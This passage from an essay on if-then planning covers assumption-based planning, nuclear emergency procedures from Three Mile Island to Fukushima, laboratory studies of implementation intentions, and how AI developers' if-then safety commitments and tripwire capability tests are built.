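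4. *Choose shaping actions*, which try to keep the assumption true, or to make it false if that would be better.
5. *Choose hedging actions*, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway.

In a later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar illustrates the steps with dinner on a restaurant patio. The weather forecast is a signpost. Reserving a table and having an unreliable car repaired are shaping actions. Asking a neighbour beforehand whether you could borrow their car is a hedging action. The most dangerous assumption may be one the host never thinks about, such as that the guest likes seafood.

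For the Army, Dewar and colleagues drew 23 assumptions, 15 of them explicit, from a draft of its future doctrine and from interviews with the people who wrote it. One explicit assumption was that the Army would fight alongside other countries' forces. This assumption was not load-bearing, because the Army would operate much the same way if it fought alone. But the doctrine depended on American long-range weapons being effective, and it included no plan for what to do if they weren't.

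To find out which assumptions were vulnerable, the team asked 16 experts to imagine that they had been asleep for 30 years. They could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world to work out what the Army's job had become. The questions showed which changes the experts thought would matter, without requiring them to predict anything. The team used the questions to pick four vulnerable assumptions, including the one about long-range weapons. For that assumption, the signposts were demonstrations of technology that could defeat the weapons, and the main shaping action was research to keep the weapons effective.

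Planners applying the method to the Dyle plan would have identified the assumption that the main German attack would cross central Belgium. German tanks gathering opposite Luxembourg would have been a signpost, and keeping the Seventh Army near Reims would have been a hedge.

### Signposts have to be chosen in advance too

A signpost is a kind of trigger, so it seems to have the original problem too. A planner who can't list every event that might upset the plan presumably can't list every warning sign either. Dewar and colleagues have a reasonable but partial reply.

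A planner can look for assumptions in the plan itself instead of searching the whole future, and many different events can break the same assumption. For decades the US Army assumed that it would have large forces stationed in Europe. This could have become false because an enemy overran Europe, because the Europeans asked the Americans to leave, or because American voters wanted the troops home. The actual cause was the disappearance of the Soviet threat, which Dewar and colleagues say would not have looked like the most plausible one. A planner who had asked "what if our forces aren't in Europe?" could have done much of the preparation without thinking of that cause.

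To hedge, planners suppose that an assumption has already failed, decide what they would wish they had done, and do some of it now. To picture the failure vividly, they need a plausible story of its cause, but the hedge may still help if the actual cause is different.

The method also has a rule for when to rely on a signpost. The planner estimates how soon the assumption could fail, how much warning there would be, and how long the action would take. She can wait if the warning would leave enough time to act. Without warning, she can still wait if the action is quick enough to help after the failure. Otherwise she should consider acting now.

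If an assumption is safe for 25 years and preparing for its failure takes eight, the planner has 17 years to watch for warning signs. If another is safe for 20 years and preparation takes 20, work has to start at once, whatever the signs show. Dewar and colleagues cite the anti-tank weapons of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war as a case in which warning signs failed to prevent surprise, and take this as a reason to hedge immediately against the failure of American long-range weapons.

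So the plan need not depend on signposts where they are least reliable. But this works best for hedges that barely disrupt current work. Dewar and colleagues accept that an organisation may want clear evidence of failure before it takes a more disruptive hedging action, and it will then need a signpost.

Good signposts are also hard to find. An opponent may fake them, and real ones may be ambiguous. One of the four assumptions was that the Army would continue to play a primary role in keeping the world stable. A workshop looked for an event that would clearly show this role was ending, and couldn't find one. The deployment of United Nations troops to Croatia, for instance, might have been an isolated case.

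A hedge can also cause the failure it was meant to prepare for. Dewar and colleagues compare this to backing away from a wild animal, which gives you a head start but may provoke the attack. Russia's secret preparations in July 1914 carried a similar risk.

In assumption-based planning, planners consider the failure of one assumption at a time, unless they have a clear reason to study a particular combination, because there are soon too many combinations to examine. But assumptions can fail together, as the three behind the 2001 hijacking protocol did on the morning of September 11, and a separate remedy for each might not have been enough.

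Assumption-based planning can still fail because of an assumption that nobody notices. Dewar and colleagues admit that planners can't know when they have found all their assumptions, although repeating the exercise should uncover more. Dewar recommends showing the list to outsiders and telling them that these are all the assumptions the planners could think of, since a newcomer may see something the planners take for granted. This gives people a better chance of finding the assumption that matters, but they can still miss it.

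The method also needs a plan that involves real choices. Dewar and colleagues tried it on a list of equipment that the Army would want with an unlimited budget, and learned little. The list had something for almost any future, so it revealed no particular view of the future.

There is little evidence that assumption-based planning prevents surprises. Dewar and colleagues write that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and they judge theirs by whether planners find it useful. Dewar's later examples are anecdotes from his own practice. In late 2000 he told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company seemed to be assuming the economic boom would continue. The planner agreed that they should consider a downturn, but the market fell before they had finished. Dewar concludes that the company was neither entirely prepared nor entirely surprised.

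## Nuclear emergency procedures from Three Mile Island to Fukushima

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the American nuclear industry changed the conditions that triggered its emergency plans, to try to make the plans work in accidents nobody had anticipated. Until then, power stations had used *event-based* procedures, with a separate set of instructions for each kind of accident, such as a burst pipe or a loss of outside power. The crew worked out from gauges and alarms which accident they were facing, then followed the instructions for it. They could misdiagnose the accident and follow the wrong instructions, or face one for which no instructions had been written.

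A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, because the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6 or 7 per cent of full power. In a pressurised water reactor, pumps push high-pressure water through the core, where it picks up heat, and then through steam generators, where it passes the heat to a separate supply of water. If the core loses too much water, the fuel overheats and melts.

### The accident at Three Mile Island

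The accident at the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, began at about four in the morning on 28 March 1979.

1. The pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped, probably because of a fault in the equipment that purified the water.
2. The reactor's coolant could no longer get rid of its heat, so its pressure rose. Within seconds a relief valve opened and the reactor shut down automatically.
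3. The pressure fell and the valve should have closed, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. The light showed only whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal to open.
4. About two minutes later, emergency cooling came on automatically and pumped water into the reactor.
5. The operators cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100.
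6. Coolant escaped through the valve until 6:22, when the crew closed a second valve on the same pipe. By then much of the core had been out of the water, and roughly half of it melted.

The operators cut the flow because a gauge showed a high water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling pipes. The tank normally holds both water and steam, and the steam acts as a cushion that keeps the pressure steady. When water fills the rest of the system, the level in the tank is a good guide to the total amount of water. But the stuck valve was at the top of the tank. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system boiled, and the steam pushed water into the tank and towards the open valve. The level in the tank was therefore high even though the reactor was losing water.

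The operators had learned in training not to let the tank fill completely, because without the steam cushion a small change in temperature can cause a damaging change in pressure. When they saw a high level, they reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, which would have been right if the system had been full, but it was not. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that leaving the emergency cooling alone would have prevented the core damage even with the valve stuck open.

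### Why the procedures did not fit

The procedure for a loss of coolant listed falling pressure and a falling level in the pressurizer among the signs. The crew saw the pressure fall but the level rise, so the readings did not match the accident described in the procedure.

The operators at Three Mile Island also had procedures that applied to the situation. Under one, a temperature of 200°F in the drain pipe below the relief valve indicated that the valve was open. Under another, the crew had to close a second valve at 130°F. But a valve had been leaking slightly for some time, so the pipe was usually hot. Because of these earlier false alarms, the operators discounted the reading even when it reached 285°F, and they failed to follow the procedures.

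Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a similar one happened at the Davis-Besse station in Ohio. A relief valve stuck open, the level in the pressurizer rose, and the operators cut back emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which built both reactors, urged the company to give operators clearer instructions about when to reduce emergency cooling. It had not done so by March 1979. Regulators were concentrating on large pipe breaks, so planners neglected small leaks through a valve, though they knew these could happen.

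Other investigations called operator error the fundamental cause of the accident at Three Mile Island. The President's Commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but did not think operator error explained why they had turned it down. Planners need that explanation more than they need to assign blame, because another crew with the same training and the same gauge would probably have done the same thing.

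### Measuring the state of the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required better procedures after the Three Mile Island accident. In the new *symptom-based* procedures, the triggers are measured conditions such as temperature, pressure and water flow, which the crew can respond to without knowing what caused them.

In the version for reactors designed by Westinghouse, crews protect six *critical safety functions*. In order of priority, these are to keep the nuclear reaction stopped, cool the core, remove heat through the steam generators, protect the reactor vessel from cracking, keep the containment building intact, and maintain the right amount of coolant. Crews still try to identify the accident, because instructions written for a particular fault usually work better when the diagnosis is right. Meanwhile one of them, the shift technical advisor, checks each function against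 a short decision tree. If a result is red, the crew must leave most other procedures and restore that function.

For heat removal, the decision path runs roughly as follows:

1. Check whether at least one steam generator has enough water. If so, there is no red condition.
2. If none has, check whether enough water is flowing into them. If so, keep filling them.
3. If both checks fail, the function is red. Go to the procedure for a lost *heat sink*, meaning that the reactor has nowhere to send its heat.
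4. Try to restore the flow, first with the backup pumps and then with the main ones. If neither works, lower the pressure in the steam generators so that a weaker set of pumps can supply them.
5. If the steam generators are nearly dry, start emergency cooling and open the reactor's relief valves deliberately. Hot coolant escapes while cold water replaces it.

The crew follows the same path whether the flow stopped because of a faulty valve, a fire or a maintenance worker's mistake. Short plans generally have to group many cases under one condition in this way. The last step is a poor way to cool a reactor because it releases coolant into the containment building, but it gives the crew an option when all the better ones have failed.

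The new procedures also changed the rule for stopping emergency cooling. A high level in the pressurizer is no longer enough. The pressure must also be steady or rising, the steam generators must be able to remove heat, and the coolant must be safely below its boiling point. The crew at Three Mile Island could not have met these conditions while the valve was open and the coolant was boiling.

### Crews in emergencies with gaps in the procedures

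*An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994) tested for the NRC whether operators with instructions this detailed need only read each step and carry it out. Up to 11 crews at each of two power stations faced emergencies on full training simulators during their regular retraining. The crews of four or five people included working operators and licensed administrative staff. The researchers analysed video recordings of 38 runs, looking for things the crews did that no step had told them to do.

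In the first of two kinds of emergency, coolant leaked from the high-pressure reactor system into a low-pressure system that runs partly outside the containment building. A relief valve then sent some of the coolant to a tank inside the building, and the tank burst. The early signs resembled an ordinary leak inside the building, so the crews ended up following the procedure for that kind of leak. In the second, the steam generators lost their water supply and a relief valve leaked although its indicator showed it was closed, much as at Three Mile Island. Each station had its own version of both emergencies.

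| Scenario | Gap in the procedures | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Leak, first station | A step said to find and isolate the leak, but not how | Eight of 11 crews found a single plausible cause for all the signs |
| Leak, second station | The rules for moving between procedures kept eight of nine crews from the right one | All nine found the problem in the low-pressure system |
| Lost heat sink, first station | Only a general caution covered restarting emergency cooling | Most crews waited for a more explicit instruction |
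| Lost heat sink, second station | Once the water supply was back, some steps would have cut it off again | Most crews recognised the unsuitable steps and did not follow them |

The second station had a procedure for this kind of leak. Crews could move to it from the ordinary leak procedure if they found radiation in a neighbouring building. Roth and colleagues timed the scenario so that the radiation would appear after the crew had passed the step where they checked for it, and the rules gave them no reason to go back. Six crews reached the step before the radiation appeared, and two followed a route that bypassed it.

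Five of the nine crews realised early that the leak was unusual because there was too little humidity and radiation inside containment to account for how quickly the reactor was losing coolant. Others noticed the burst tank and worked through everything that might have filled it. Three crews consulted the right procedure on their own initiative, although the rules had not led them to it.

Timing mattered more at the first station. Five crews noticed an early alarm from the low-pressure system, and four of them soon identified a problem there. Six crews missed the alarm, and four of those identified the problem only after an instructor playing a worker in the other building telephoned them. By then the pipe had burst and, in a real accident, nobody could have isolated the leak, so noticing that the situation was different did these crews little good.

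Some crews were also reluctant to act without written instructions. Ten of the 11 thought of closing a valve that might stop the leak. Six closed it straight away and four waited, three of them because no procedure included that step. The crews that went ahead had reasons to think closing it was safe. One pointed out that they could reopen the valve, and another that the pumps it served were already off.

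One crew at the second station got stuck in a loop. With the emergency pumps running, the pressure rose slightly, so under the rules they had to switch to a procedure for turning the pumps off. They turned off all but one, the pressure fell, and they had to return to the first procedure, where they turned the pumps on again. The pumps were just keeping up with the leak, so this could have gone on indefinitely. The shift technical advisor saw that they needed to reach a third procedure, for cooling the reactor and lowering its pressure. He suggested leaving a pump off so that the pressure would still be falling when they reached the step that kept diverting them. An expert on the procedures later preferred to turn the pumps on and ignore the diversion. Both solutions required understanding what the steps were for and departing from the text.

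In the lost-heat-sink scenarios, most crews worked out without help from the procedures that the relief valve was leaking. But at the first station they had switched off the automatic start of emergency cooling, as an earlier step required. The only guidance on restarting it by hand was a caution that this might be necessary "if conditions degrade". Most crews did not realise the decision was theirs, and let conditions get worse until they reached a definite limit. Waiting was not obviously wrong, because restarting could have delayed the return of the water supply. But few crews showed signs of weighing the two risks.

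In every scenario at least one crew, or about 10 per cent, had difficulty finding and responding to the problem. Roth and colleagues concluded that operators still need to form their own picture of an accident and judge whether the procedure suits it. The Westinghouse guidelines themselves require operators to use some judgement to avoid undoing a repair when they return to an earlier procedure.

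The experiment can't show how often real accidents involve such gaps, because the researchers built the scenarios around them. The crews also knew the research was about challenging emergencies, which may have made them more suspicious than usual. Every crew had procedures, so the experiment can't compare them with crews relying on judgement alone. The results do show that having a procedure doesn't stop most trained crews from noticing that it fits badly, as long as their instruments work.

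### Fukushima

At 14:46 on 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi station in Japan. The three reactors that were running shut down, and diesel generators started as planned. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded the site, which stood ten metres above the sea. The three reactors lost generator power. Reactors 1 and 2 also lost their batteries, and the lights and most of the gauges in their shared control room went out.

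Fukushima Daiichi had event-based procedures, symptom-based procedures, and guidelines for accidents in which the core was already damaged. All of them depended on readings that the crew could no longer take. The International Atomic Energy Agency found in *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) that the operators had neither the training nor the equipment for losing power and cooling at several reactors at once. The Japanese parliament's investigation commission (2012) reported that the severe accident manual, which workers had to read by torchlight, was missing diagrams.

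The first reactor had a cooling system that could work without pumps. Steam rose to a tank of cold water, condensed and ran back into the reactor. The operators had been opening and closing one of its valves, as their procedure required, to stop the reactor from cooling too fast, and the valve was closed when the wave arrived. Without power they could not tell whether the system was working, and managers elsewhere on the site believed for hours that it was. That evening workers got a water-level gauge going again, and it showed water about 20 centimetres above the fuel. The reading was wrong, and later analyses indicate that the fuel was already uncovered and melting.

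A wrong water level reading had misled the crew at Three Mile Island too, but they had other gauges that contradicted it, and the new procedures required crews to check several readings together. At Fukushima, operators had very little to check the water level reading against. The response also needed power. To release pressure from the first reactor's containment, workers had to open valves that normally ran on electricity and compressed air. They began on the morning of 12 March and did not succeed until about 14:30. All three reactors that had been running eventually melted down.

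Staff improvised throughout, wiring car batteries to gauges and pumping water into the reactors with fire engines. The company had bought the engines to fight fires, after an earthquake in 2007 caused one at another of its stations. Nobody had written a procedure for using them to cool a reactor or decided whose job it would be, which caused delays. Some of the water also ran off into other parts of the plant.

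As at Three Mile Island, planners at Fukushima had considered the danger but not prepared for it. A 1990 Japanese safety guide said that designers did not need to consider a long loss of power, because someone would repair the power lines or the generators. In 2008 the plant's operator calculated that a tsunami at the site might reach 15.7 metres, but it did not build defences against a wave of that height.

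### Equipment for an unspecified accident

In March 2012 the NRC ordered American stations to prepare for losing all mains and generator power, together with their normal source of cooling water, at every reactor on a site at once. The order covered any natural disaster that might cause this, including one nobody had predicted. The industry's answer, which it calls FLEX, relies on portable pumps, generators, hoses and cables, and has three phases:

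1. The crew keeps the reactors cool with batteries and other installed equipment.
2. Staff bring portable equipment from protected stores on the site and connect it.
3. Further equipment arrives from national depots near Memphis and Phoenix, which are supposed to deliver within 24 hours.

A station keeps one set of the main portable equipment for each reactor, plus a spare set. Crews also have instructions for taking essential readings with hand-held meters, which addresses part of what went wrong in the control room at Fukushima.

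The NRC made these requirements permanent in a rule that took effect in September 2019. Stations must be able to cool the core and spent fuel and protect the containment building, and they must train staff to use the equipment. The rule also includes a requirement, which the NRC introduced after the attacks of 11 September 2001, that stations prepare for the loss of large areas of a plant to explosions or fire. According to the parliamentary commission, Japan's regulator had learned of that requirement but had not passed it on to the power companies.

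The rule is weaker than the one the NRC's staff proposed. By three votes to two, the commissioners dropped a provision that would have required stations to protect the equipment against the latest estimates of floods and earthquakes. A storage building designed to an older estimate could be flooded just when the equipment inside is needed. Guidelines for managing a core that has already melted also remained voluntary.

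Plans that rely on portable equipment still assume that batteries and some installed cooling will keep working until the portable pumps are ready. At Fukushima's first reactor, the installed cooling stopped almost at once and the fuel was uncovered within a few hours, while managers thought the reactor was safe. A spare pump in a dry building would have helped only if somebody had known to connect it immediately.

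### Which events the new triggers covered

The same tsunami knocked out the seawater cooling at three of the four reactors at Fukushima Daini, a second station about 12 kilometres to the south, but one outside power line survived and the control room gauges kept working. The operators could therefore monitor the water level and pressure and add water as their procedures required. About 200 people laid roughly nine kilometres of heavy cable by hand to restart the cooling pumps. All four reactors were in cold shutdown by 15 March.

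The damage at Daini was less severe, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instruments. But Daini is the closest case so far to a counterexample to the claim that if-then plans fail whenever an event occurs that they don't cover. Nobody had written a procedure for that tsunami, but the operators didn't need one to know that a reactor was short of water. The cable-laying was improvised, but the procedures helped give people time to do it.

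Symptom-based triggers can cover a cause or combination of faults that nobody listed, provided it produces a condition the crew can measure and the crew still has the means to respond. They covered much of what happened at Daini, but at Daiichi the tsunami took away both the measurements and the means to respond. The simulator crews had working instruments, but in some cases a sign appeared after the step that checked for it, and in others one safety function competed with another. Those crews needed to understand the purpose of the steps well enough to know when to depart from them, and more portable pumps would not have helped.

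## Laboratory experiments on people who make if-then plans

The studies of reactor crews and company commanders had no comparison group working without instructions, but psychologists who study personal plans can include one. They give everyone the same goal, randomly choose who also gets an if-then plan for reaching it, and then present something the plan doesn't mention.

In 1993, the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer distinguished goal intentions from implementation intentions. A *goal intention* specifies what somebody wants, such as to eat more fruit. An *implementation intention* is an if-then plan for achieving it, such as "if I want a snack, I will eat an apple first".

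### How well personal plans work

Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, combined 94 tests and found that adding a plan to a goal had an average effect of d = 0.65. The statistic d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.65 means that the average planner does better than about 74 per cent of people who have only the goal. Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2025), in *The when and how of planning*, analysed 642 tests and found effects between 0.27 and 0.66. At the lower end, the average planner does better than about 61 per cent of people who have only the goal. Plans worked better when they had an if-then form, when people rehearsed them, and when people strongly wanted to reach the goal.

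Some of the differences are large in practical terms. In one study, 64 per cent of women who had planned a breast self-examination did one, compared with 14 per cent of those who had not planned one. Most of the women who had no plan and did not do the examination said they had forgotten.

Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer, in *Goal Implementation*, attribute such results to two processes. The "if" part of a plan makes people quicker to notice the cue. In one experiment, students had to redeem a coupon on their way out of a cafeteria. Those with a plan recognised words related to the cue faster, and more of them redeemed the coupon. The "then" part makes the response more automatic. People who had planned to press a button quickly when they saw the number 3 did so even while doing a second, demanding task.

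Both processes could cause trouble when something unplanned happens, because somebody watching for one cue may overlook others and an automatic response may be hard to hold back. In *Flexible Tenacity in Goal Pursuit*, Gollwitzer, Parks-Stamm and colleagues (2007) therefore asked whether the benefits of planning come with a loss of flexibility.

### Overlooking another way to the goal

In 2012, E. J. Masicampo and Roy Baumeister had 102 undergraduates visit a series of websites and answer questions about each. Along the way, the students had to find the year the actor Bill Murray was born, using any site they liked. Some typed a plan to look it up when they got to IMDb, a film database, while the others typed only the goal. The researchers sent some students to both IMDb and Wikipedia, and others only to Wikipedia.

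Planners who reached IMDb were more likely to find the answer than students with just a goal, but planners who saw only Wikipedia did worse than those students. According to Scientific American, about two thirds of the planners overlooked the answer when the session ended early with Wikipedia on their screens.

The narrow focus harmed planners only if the session ended before the planned opportunity came up. A planner who ignored Wikipedia lost nothing if IMDb appeared later in the session. The result therefore applies most directly to emergencies in which the unplanned opportunity is also the last one.

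Parks-Stamm, Gollwitzer and Gabriele Oettingen had found a similar but milder cost in 2007. They asked 56 undergraduates to listen to a story, pick out every five-letter word and type its first letter. All the students knew that "Laura" and "mouse" would come up often, but only some made if-then plans for those two words. Bieleke, Keller and Gollwitzer (2021), in *If-then planning*, give the average scores:

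| Words correctly identified | Goal only | Goal and plan |
|---|---|---|
| "Laura" and "mouse" | 19.7 | 21.4 |
| Other five-letter words | 12.4 | 10.6 |

The totals are almost identical, at 32.1 and 32.0. The plan shifted the students' attention to the planned words without helping them find more words overall. The two planned words made up half of the opportunities, and the plan would have raised the total only if they had made up slightly more than half. The evidence that the plan made students find fewer of the other words is weak, however. If the two groups were the same size, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that loss runs from just below zero to almost four words.

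In a second study, the same researchers had students listen for words beginning with D and type the number of letters in each. Those with plans for "Danny" and "dragon" responded to these words more often than the other students did, and did just as well on the remaining D-words.

The two tasks were difficult for different reasons. Noticing a five-letter word in a spoken story takes concentration, so attention given to "mouse" is not available for other words. In the other task, anyone can hear that a word starts with D, and the effort goes into counting its letters. Having the count for "dragon" ready saves effort without drawing attention away from other words. This suggests that a plan does more harm when the unplanned opportunity is hard to notice than when it is obvious but awkward to act on. Wikipedia is a partial exception because it was on the screen, but the planners had other questions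 to answer and no reason to think the session was about to end.

### Cues that look alike

Bieleke et al. (2018) pointed out that psychologists had paid surprisingly little attention to situations outside the plan. They ran three experiments in which 284 undergraduates classified geometric figures by pressing one of two keys. In the third, some students planned to press the right key as fast as possible when they saw one particular figure, such as a plain square, and others had only the goal of classifying it quickly. The remaining figures either resembled the planned one or didn't, and needed either the same key or the other one. The error rates were as follows:

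| Figure | Goal only | Goal and plan |
|---|---|---|
| The planned figure | 2.7% | 3.8% |
| Looks similar, same key | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| Looks similar, other key | 5.7% | 9.5% |
| Looks different, same key | 9.5% | 16.3% |
| Looks different, other key | 6.8% | 7.7% |

The planners were about a tenth of a second faster on the planned figure. They were also faster on similar figures that needed the same key, so the plan helped with some cases it didn't list. The extra errors on similar figures that needed the other key are small-scale false matches, because a figure that looked like the trigger set off the planned response. The extra errors on different-looking figures that needed the same key resemble missed triggers, because the planned response was right but the figure didn't set it off.

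The planners were also somewhat faster on every other kind of figure, so haste may explain some of their errors. It probably doesn't explain the pattern of errors, because on figures that looked different and needed the other key, the planners were 44 milliseconds faster but made hardly any more errors.

In an earlier experiment by Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran, planners responded faster to the right cue but were no more likely to respond to similar, inappropriate ones. Any increase in false matches is only a few percentage points, and planners still classified most unplanned figures correctly.

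Drivers in a simulator showed the same limited carry-over. Brewster and colleagues (2016) had 139 British motorists make plans for situations that tempt people to speed. Those who had planned for stationary traffic also sped less after being stuck behind a slow vehicle, but those who had planned for traffic lights turning red sped about as much as people with no plan.

One remedy is a broader trigger. Epton and Armitage (2017) gave some office workers a sheet listing ten specific obstacles to exercise and others a sheet with a single general one, being tempted not to exercise. Two months later, people who had made plans from either sheet were exercising more, with no difference between the sheets. Making more plans is less promising. Bieleke and colleagues cite studies in which planning for several situations, or adding a "plan B", made the plans less effective. Adding branches can therefore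 weaken the existing ones when a person has to remember the plan.

### Holding on to a failing plan

In the experiments described so far, the plan was sound but something else also needed attention. Jaudas, Achtziger and Gollwitzer (2006) gave people a bad plan. Participants had to find the shortest way through mazes. The researchers told them that a green arrow would mark shortcuts, but the arrow was right only 30 per cent of the time. Some participants planned to press a button as soon as it appeared.

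The planners were slower than the others to give up on the arrow when they had to judge for themselves how well it was working. When the experimenter told them they were failing, this difference disappeared. Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer suggest that the response was so quick that people didn't stop to evaluate it. The Indianapolis controllers similarly needed outside news, although they were dealing with one aircraft and not a repeated task.

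In *Nothing Will Stop Me?*, Legrand, Bieleke and colleagues (2017) examined plans that still worked but had become unpleasant to follow. Students had to choose a card of a given colour as quickly as possible. One of the two correct cards appeared 150 milliseconds before the rest, so it was the best choice for speed, but choosing it brought a penalty: a burst of noise in the first experiment, repeated key-pressing in the second and a loss of money in the third. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the penalised card in the first and last quarters of each experiment.

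| Penalty | Goal only | Goal and plan |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 73.6 → 60.2 | 72.4 → 70.0 |
| Key-pressing | 73.4 → 63.4 | 73.8 → 76.6 |
| Lost money | 59.9 → 39.0 | 72.1 → 30.5 |

Planners put up with the noise and the key-pressing, while people with only a goal began to avoid them. When the penalty was money, the planners backed off even more sharply than the others. This is good evidence that a plan doesn't make people persist regardless of the consequences. But the penalty was obvious and immediately followed each choice. In the maze, people had to notice a pattern across several disappointing results to see that the arrow was unreliable, and the planners were slow to do this.

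Working outside Gollwitzer's group, van Timmeren and de Wit (2023) found in *Instant habits versus flexible tenacity* that people with if-then plans performed worse in a later test, probably because they had learned less about which outcome went with which signal. They advise caution in using such plans when people don't already know what their actions lead to. Emergency planners are often in this position, because they write responses to events that have never happened.

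### Feeling bound by the plan

If-then plans can make people less likely to use an unexpected opportunity, and this rigidity has nothing to do with attention or habit. Häfner (2000) asked participants to fill in a questionnaire at the end of an experiment, and some of them made an if-then plan to do so. Halfway through, the computer appeared to crash, and the experimenter said that a technician would need about five minutes. The questionnaire was lying beside the monitor. Of the people with only the goal, 57 per cent filled it in during the wait, compared with 34 per cent of the planners.

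Afterwards, 98 per cent of participants said they had noticed the opportunity, but 38 per cent said they thought the experimenter would not want them to take it. Excluding these people removed the difference between the groups. They may have made up this reason later to explain why they had done nothing. If they were telling the truth, they saw the alternative but believed they weren't allowed to use it, like the reactor crew members who waited because no procedure told them to close a valve.

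### Planning to reconsider

People can also use if-then plans to abandon a failing course of action. Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007) had participants choose a strategy for a task and then compared two plans for responding to disappointing feedback. One was to switch strategy, and the other was to think about how the chosen strategy had been going.

People tend to persist with a failing choice, and both plans helped them avoid this. Those who had planned to switch did so even when there were signs of improvement. Those who had planned to think took the improvement into account and were less willing to switch. The plan to think is close to a default branch, because its trigger is that things are going badly, whatever the cause. But people need some signal that things are going badly, and the maze gave none unless the experimenter stepped in. Planning to think also gives people who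 don't want to switch a chance to talk themselves out of it. People who plan simply to switch avoid this problem, but they sometimes abandon a strategy that is recovering.

### From students to organisations

These experiments are evidence against the strong claim that if-then plans always fail when something happens that they don't cover. Planners classified at least 83 per cent of every kind of unplanned figure correctly, and about a third of them found Bill Murray's birth year on Wikipedia. The experiments give some support to the weak claim that people handle such events worse by following a plan than by using judgement, because planners did worse than people with only a goal in several tasks. The planners also knew the goal, and Masicampo and Baumeister had told them that any website would do, so stating the purpose alongside the plan did not fully remove their disadvantage.

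How far this applies to organisations depends on what causes the rigidity. In the experiments, the automatic response occurs in one person who has rehearsed one sentence, and it saves fractions of a second. It is unlikely to matter much in a committee that reads its plan from a page and argues about it for a day, because the members have time to notice alternatives, but it may matter for people whose training has made a response habitual, such as the operators at Three Mile Island.

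People outside the laboratory probably also feel the sense of obligation found in Häfner's experiment. His participants had little to fear from annoying a researcher, while employees who depart from a procedure may lose their jobs. An organisation can address this by saying in advance who may set the plan aside, but that won't help people who haven't noticed that the plan doesn't suit the situation.

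There is less evidence about plans that several people make together. Thürmer and colleagues (2017) asked groups of three students to hold up a heavy ball for as long as they could. Groups that made a shared plan for dealing with pain lasted 20 seconds longer in the second round than in the first, while average times in the three other conditions fell by between 18 and 49 seconds. But the groups with the shared plan started with the shortest times, so some of their improvement may have been chance. Their plan also covered the muscle pain that the task caused, so the experiment didn't test how a group copes with something outside its plan.

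The stakes in most of these experiments were trivial, and missing the answer on Wikipedia had no consequences for the students. Masicampo told Scientific American that he didn't expect such an obvious failure outside the laboratory. He thought people who overlook alternatives more commonly spend more time and effort than a task needs.

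## How AI companies' if-then commitments are built

In AI safety, an *if-then commitment* is a promise by a developer or regulator to require specified safeguards if an AI model reaches a specified level of ability, and to delay development or release until they are in place. The model may not exist yet when the promise is made. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework of these commitments. Holden Karnofsky helped METR, a nonprofit that works on testing AI models, develop the idea in 2023. He explained it in two papers for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, in September and December 2024.

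Karnofsky wanted AI developers to act before something goes wrong, unlike a reactor crew, because dangerous abilities could appear quickly while the safeguards against them take a long time to build. The trigger is therefore a dangerous ability, which developers look for by testing the model. He also saw the design as a compromise. People who expect dangerous abilities soon can expect safeguards soon, while those who think such abilities will never arrive give up little more than the cost of the tests.

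### From trigger to response

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to make such weapons, and very few of those want to. A widely available model that could coach anyone through the work would remove that protection. His commitment works like this:

1. *Set the threshold.* Karnofsky calls it a *tripwire capability*. Here it is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.
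2. *Start with easy tests.* Testers ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. If it does worse than a person working without an advanced model, it is probably far from the threshold.
3. *Move to harder tests.* Novices with access to the model attempt laboratory tasks as difficult as the steps in making a weapon, but with a harmless substitute.
4. *Leave a buffer.* The developer acts when the tests suggest that the ability is near, without waiting for proof that the model has it.
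5. *Put the safeguards in place.* The developer releases the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice. It also protects the model's *weights*, the numbers that a thief would need in order to run a copy. A *red team* tries to get round the restrictions, and the developer accepts them only if the team fails.
6. *Otherwise, hold back.* A developer that can't provide these safeguards doesn't release the model or even store it. Karnofsky thinks this would probably mean pausing development as soon as warning signs appear.

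The last step is the costly one, and he didn't expect voluntary promises to bind companies to it indefinitely. He suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause letting a company stop complying if a rival without such commitments was close to building a more capable model.

A model that can't answer questions about biology is unlikely to be able to guide a novice through making a weapon, but one that answers them well may still be far from able to. Because passing such easy tests doesn't show that a model is dangerous, Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed *limit evals*, the hardest tests that anyone could run within about a year. In one, the model would have to guide an amateur through the whole of a safe task as difficult as producing the weapon. If it succeeded, testers would have no practical way to show that it lacked the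 dangerous ability, and Karnofsky thought the developer should then act as though the model might well have it.

The same paper proposes six thresholds:

- advising a novice on a chemical or biological weapon;
- helping a moderately resourced state to make far more damaging ones;
- making professional persuasion much more cost-effective;
- strengthening such a state's cyber operations;
- speeding up the discovery or use of valuable software vulnerabilities;
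- automating or greatly accelerating AI research.

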